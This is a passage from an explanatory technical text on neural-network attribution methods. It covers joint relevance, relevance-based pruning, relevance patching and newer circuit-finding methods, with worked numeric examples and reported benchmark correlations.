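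A heatmap for one channel shows where in an image the channel's evidence is, but not what the channel detects. Achtibat and colleagues therefore collect the images in a dataset for which each channel receives the most relevance. An older method collects the images in which a neuron is most active, but a neuron can be very active without affecting the prediction. A person still has to decide what the collected images have in common. If a channel's top images all show feathers, "feathers" is a reasonable guess about what it detects, but the guess has to be checked on other images.

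One can repeat the procedure layer by layer, always following the most relevant channel. Xiong and colleagues point out that this greedy search can miss the most important combination of channels. Suppose channel A has a relevance of 5, made up of 3 and 2 from two channels below, and channel B has a relevance of 4, made up of 7 and −3. The search follows A and finds a connection with a relevance of 3, but misses B's connection with a relevance of 7.

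### Joint scores for neurons in several layers

Xiong and colleagues' normalized relevance measure puts all these procedures into one notation. It divides every path's relevance by the total, so that all paths together have a relevance of 1. The joint relevance of neurons in different layers is then the sum over the paths that pass through all of them, and one can define a conditional relevance as in probability theory:

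$$R(i\,|\,j) = \frac{R(i, j)}{R(j)}.$$

In the two-input network, the joint relevance of input 1 and hidden neuron 1 is 6/7, and the relevance of hidden neuron 1 alone is 3/7. Dividing the first by the second gives the conditional relevance of input 1 given hidden neuron 1, which is 2, the same fraction that the plain rule used. An ordinary heatmap shows the joint relevance of each pixel and the chosen output, while concept relevance propagation computes the joint relevance of the pixel, the output and a hidden neuron.

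Relevance can be negative, so it behaves only partly like probability. A conditional relevance of 2 is not a proportion in the usual sense. In this example, including a neuron from another layer raises the joint relevance from 3/7 to 6/7, although Xiong and colleagues write that doing so lowers it, as including another event lowers a probability. If the paths through a neuron cancel exactly, all conditional relevances given that neuron are defined as zero, however much positive and negative relevance passes through it.

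Joint relevances also don't divide the score among all the neurons of a network, because the relevances in each layer add up to the full score. Xiong and colleagues suggest a second definition that does divide it, by splitting each path's relevance equally among the neurons on the path. In the example, the output neuron would get 7/3, the hidden neurons 1 and 4/3, and the inputs 4/3 and 1, for a total of 7. They leave the uses of this definition to future work.

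To test joint relevance, they compared it with what happens when one removes neurons. For a set $S_1$ in one layer and a set $S_2$ in another, the joint contribution is

$$C = f(x) - f(x;\setminus S_1) - f(x;\setminus S_2) + f(x;\setminus S_1, S_2),$$

where the backslash marks what is missing. This isolates the part of the effect that needs both sets. For the two-input network, setting removed neurons to zero gives:

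| Path | Relevance | Joint contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, hidden neuron 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Input 2, hidden neuron 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Input 1, hidden neuron 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Input 2, hidden neuron 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Sum | 7 | 2 |

The signs agree, but two of the four sizes differ. Without input 1, hidden neuron 1 would have a pre-activation of −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The input therefore raises the neuron's activation by only 1, from 0 to 1, while the plain rule assigns the input the full weighted activation of 2.

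Xiong and colleagues measured the correlation between the two quantities in a digit classifier under the plain rule, and in VGG-16 on 100 photographs. In VGG-16, they scored pairs of channels and pairs of clusters (groups of image positions with similar activations).

| Score | Digits, two layers | Digits, three layers | VGG-16, channels | VGG-16, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
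| Sum of separate relevances | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Change when removing the whole set | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Sum of activations | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Joint relevance predicts interactions very well between the two hidden layers of the small network, but only moderately in the other cases. The competing scores were not designed to measure interactions, so they should be easy to beat, yet joint relevance beats them only slightly for clusters. The VGG-16 tests used the positive-weights rule in the convolutional layers, which may have lowered the correlation because that rule can't show one channel counteracting another.

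In the photographs, the pair of channels with the highest joint relevance often highlighted one part of the animal, such as a bird's head or a whale's fins, while the ordinary heatmap highlighted more of the picture.

A further experiment was meant to show why the scores need a fixed total. A recurrent network read 100 symbols, of which only the 80th determined the answer. The normalized scores were highest for that symbol, while the unnormalized ones exploded towards the beginning of the sequence. The comparison is somewhat contrived, because the rule had $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0$, which violates the constraint $\alpha + \beta = 1$. If every step multiplies the total by 1.5, the scores will inevitably explode over dozens of steps, and following the constraint would have prevented this.

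### Removing neurons with little relevance

If a neuron receives almost no relevance over many inputs, the network may be able to do without it. Removing such neurons, or pruning, makes a network smaller and faster. VGG-16, for example, has about 138 million weights and takes up more than 500 megabytes. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, whose co-authors include several of LRP's inventors, used relevance to decide what to remove from convolutional networks:

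1. Run a set of reference images through the network and compute relevances with the positive-weights rule.
2. Add up the relevance within each filter.
3. Remove the filters with the lowest totals, together with their connections.
4. Retrain the network briefly if there is enough data, and repeat until it is small enough or its accuracy drops too far.

Other pruning criteria use the size of the weights, the gradient, or a Taylor expansion of the training loss. Their scores often differ in scale from layer to layer, so one has to rescale them before ranking all the filters of a network together. Yeom and colleagues argue that conservation makes this unnecessary, since every layer has the same total relevance. But the fixed total also means that the average filter in a layer of 512 has an eighth of the relevance of the average filter in a layer of 64, so a single ranking tends to remove filters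 from the wide layers first. This may well be desirable, because wide layers probably contain more duplicate filters, but conservation doesn't show that it is.

Yeom and colleagues tested four network architectures on several image datasets. Relevance was competitive with or better than the other criteria when the network was retrained, and clearly better on all the datasets when it was not. The second result matters when someone adapts a large network to a small task and has too few images to retrain it. The test is useful evidence about hidden relevance because it measures the accuracy of the remaining network and requires no judgement about heatmaps.

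The ranking depends on the reference images. In the two-input network, the input (1, 5) switches hidden neuron 1 off, and hidden neuron 2 produces the whole output of 13. If all the reference inputs were like this one, hidden neuron 1 would have no relevance, and removing it would change none of their outputs. But at (2, 1) only hidden neuron 1 is active, and removing it would reduce the output from 10.5 to 0. The positive-weights rule also gives no relevance to a neuron that only lowers the score under study, even if removing that neuron would cause mistakes on other images.

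*Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) describes several successor methods. One uses DeepLIFT scores to remove filters while the network is running. Another uses relevance to prune the network and to choose how many bits to use for each remaining weight.

In transformers, the natural unit to score is often the attention head, one of several attention operations that a layer runs in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. A head's relevance is the sum of the relevances of the numbers it outputs. Elena Voita and colleagues used LRP in 2019 to rank the heads of translation models. To prune the models, they trained a mask that switched heads off, rather than removing the lowest-ranked heads. Sayed Mohammad Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues applied LRP-guided pruning to language models in a 2025 study cited in *RelP*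 (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025). They wanted smaller models, but they also used pruning to isolate circuits, the small sets of components that together produce a particular behaviour.

### Relevance patching

The usual test of whether a component belongs to a circuit is activation patching. One runs the model on an original prompt and on a second prompt, the patch, which differs in a way that should change the answer. Then one runs the original again, but overwrites the activation of a single component $n$ with its value from the patch. The effect of the component is

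$$c(n) = \mathcal{L}\bigl(x_{\text{orig}} \,\big|\, n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{patch}})\bigr) - \mathcal{L}(x_{\text{orig}}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a number computed from the output, such as the difference between the scores of two possible next words. This measures a causal effect directly, but it takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient:

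$$\hat c(n) = \bigl(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{orig}})\bigr)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}.$$

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, including Nanda, developed relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from LRP. Each relevance is an activation times a factor, $R_i = a_i\,\rho_i$, and RelP uses $\rho_i$ as the coefficient. Like attribution patching, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

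In a ReLU network under the plain rule, $\rho$ is the derivative, and the two methods are identical. They differ only at operations where LRP replaces the gradient with another rule. In these experiments, RelP held the divisor of each normalisation layer constant, replaced the slope of each activation function with the ratio $g(z)/z$, and halved the relevance at multiplicative gates in the models that have them. It used no special rule for attention, so the experiments don't test the attention rules of CP-LRP or AttnLRP.

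A single neuron with a hyperbolic tangent shows when the replacement helps. Its pre-activation is 2 in the original run, where the slope is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.48:

| Pre-activation in the patch | Actual change | Estimate from the gradient | Estimate from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.07 | −0.48 |
| 0 | −0.96 | −0.14 | −0.96 |
| −2 | −1.93 | −0.28 | −1.93 |

The gradient measures the neuron's response to small changes, which is weak because the neuron is close to its maximum. The ratio is exact when the patch sets the neuron to zero and far better than the gradient for a complete reversal, but worse for the moderate change in the first row. Swapping activations between prompts often causes large changes, which would explain why LRP coefficients do well at this task.

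Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both estimates on indirect object identification, a common test for language models. In a sentence such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", the next word should be "Anna". The patch swaps the roles of the two people. Across 100 such pairs of prompts, the researchers compared both estimates with actual patching for the outputs of attention layers, the outputs of the fully connected blocks between them, and the residual stream, which is the running total to which every block adds its output. The table gives the correlation with actual patching for four of the eight models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

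| Model | Residual stream | Attention | Fully connected blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. Its advantage was usually small for attention, where the gradient already did well in most models, and large for the fully connected blocks and the residual stream. Nanda had earlier traced the gradient's failure in the residual stream to its large activations and to layer normalisation, one of the operations RelP treats differently.

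The correlations were weakest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where even RelP reached only 0.55 to 0.62. One model of that size isn't enough to establish a trend, so it's unclear how well RelP would work on the much larger models now in use. Correlation also doesn't measure whether estimates have the right scale, so estimates that were always twice the true effect would score a perfect 1. The results are therefore better evidence that RelP can rank components than that its values match the true effects.

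The second experiment looked for circuits in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, that make a verb agree with its subject. The units were features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units, which are often easier to interpret than neurons. To evaluate a circuit $C$, one replaces everything outside it with average activations and computes its faithfulness,

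$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(C) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing)}{\mathcal{L}(M) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. A circuit that restores three quarters of the difference scores 0.75. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with 10 steps, and somewhat more faithful when the units were neurons, at a fraction of the computation.

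Both tasks use ready-made pairs of prompts and have one-word answers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues name prompts without a known counterpart and longer generated texts as the next problems to solve.

### Two newer methods for finding components

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) scores a language model's components without a second prompt. It starts from the vector the model uses to compute the score of one next word, and carries this vector backward through every layer. A component's score is the product of its output with the vector that reaches it. The method is closely related to AttnLRP. It holds the divisors of normalisation layers constant, uses the same Taylor expansion of the softmax, and by default gives half of a product's share to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys.

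Jantsch and colleagues compared relevance scores with actual patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 200 indirect-object prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods agreed on 14 of the top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them have almost no effect and their order is mostly noise. Among the heads with a real effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and every score had the right sign. This is encouraging for a model larger than any in the RelP experiments, though they do not report the same figures for a gradient method.

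In a broader test, they ranked all heads and neurons, then switched them off or on in that order and measured the probability of the correct word. The score is the area under the probability curve for switching on minus the area for switching off, so higher is better.

| Ranking | Factual sentences | Indirect objects |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise target propagation | 123.5 | 86.9 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
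| Attention heads by size of activation | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Random | 7.8 | 5.7 |

A score can exceed 100 because part of the network can predict the answer more strongly than the whole network does, as long as the components that weaken that prediction are still switched off. On the indirect-object task, ranking the attention heads by the size of their activations worked better than any attribution method. Jantsch and colleagues reply that their ranking finds the decisive components much earlier and falls behind only when the opposing components are switched back on.

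The token scores did not add up to the target score, missing it by an average of 73 percent of its size, compared with 101 percent for gradient × input. A method can evidently rank components well while losing most of the total. The best way to split a product depended on whether tokens or components were being scored. The direct routes through values received 50 to 70 percent for tokens but only about 20 percent for components, with the rest going to the routes that control attention and gates.

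*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a score for each component instead of using propagation rules. Each training step picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ components with the highest scores, replaces the others with their values from a patch prompt, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. This produces one ranking in which each smaller circuit is contained in the next larger one.

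On the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public comparison with four language models and several tasks, a version of this method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. In the researchers' own runs, it also did significantly better than every other method they tested, including integrated gradients and AttnLRP, which they describe as a relative of RelP. They also report that their method needed less computation on the benchmark than the competing ones. LRP needs only one backward pass to explain a single prediction, but its scores for a whole task are averages over many examples, each with its own pass. AttnLRP's rankings resembled the learned ones. Weaker gradient methods differed from the learned rankings in the fully connected blocks but hardly at all in the attention heads, the same pattern that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had found for attribution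 patching.

Actual patching of single components was among the methods that performed worse. This complicates using patching as a standard, since a method could match it perfectly and still not find the best circuit. Patching one component at a time has the same weakness as leave-one-out scores, in that two heads that do the same job both look unimportant. A complete account would have to patch every combination, which takes $2^n$ runs for $n$ components.

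### Shares and causal effects

In the two-input network, removing hidden neuron 1 lowers the output from 7 to 4. This drop equals the neuron's relevance of 3 because the output neuron adds up what it receives. The inputs, one layer further down, have relevances of 4 and 3, but removing either one lowers the output by only 1. The neurons between the inputs and the output can switch off, and the relevances describe the network with those neurons in their present state. The more such neurons lie between a component and the output, the less reason there is to expect its relevance to predict the effect of an intervention.

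Arora and colleagues cite a result by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), who proved that any attribution method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to changes in its input. Complete means that the scores add up to the prediction, and linear means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Integrated gradients meet both conditions, and so does the plain rule where it coincides with them. The theorem concerns the worst case, and correlations with actual patching show that the scores often do much better on trained language models. But completeness doesn't guarantee that scores predict the effects of interventions, so this has to be tested separately.

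### From one prediction to many

Each of these scores is calculated for one input or averaged over a chosen set of inputs. Averaging can hide as much as adding up paths does. A neuron with a relevance of 2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half averages zero, the same as a neuron with a relevance of zero on every prompt.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, looked for patterns across many predictions instead of averaging them. For each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they used integrated gradients with 10 steps, not LRP, to compute how much every channel of ResNet-50 contributed to the top-scoring class. They then used a sparse autoencoder to describe each photograph's contributions as a combination of a few recurring patterns, or modes.

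At every depth, contributions involved fewer channels than activations. In the early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones elsewhere in the same image. This link faded in later layers, where a channel's contributions were more consistently positive or negative. Modes computed from contributions matched individual classes better than single channels or modes computed from activations did, especially in the middle layers. The autoencoder achieved this without receiving class labels.

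To test the modes, Melander and colleagues took the two that best matched the class "black widow" and removed the 2 percent of channels with the largest weights in them. The network largely lost its ability to recognise black widows, while its accuracy on other classes hardly changed. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise little else. Across all 1,000 classes, channels chosen from contributions worked better for this purpose than channels chosen from activations. The modes cover only the contributions to each photograph's top-scoring class, so a channel that mainly lowers the scores of the runner-up classes would barely appear in them.
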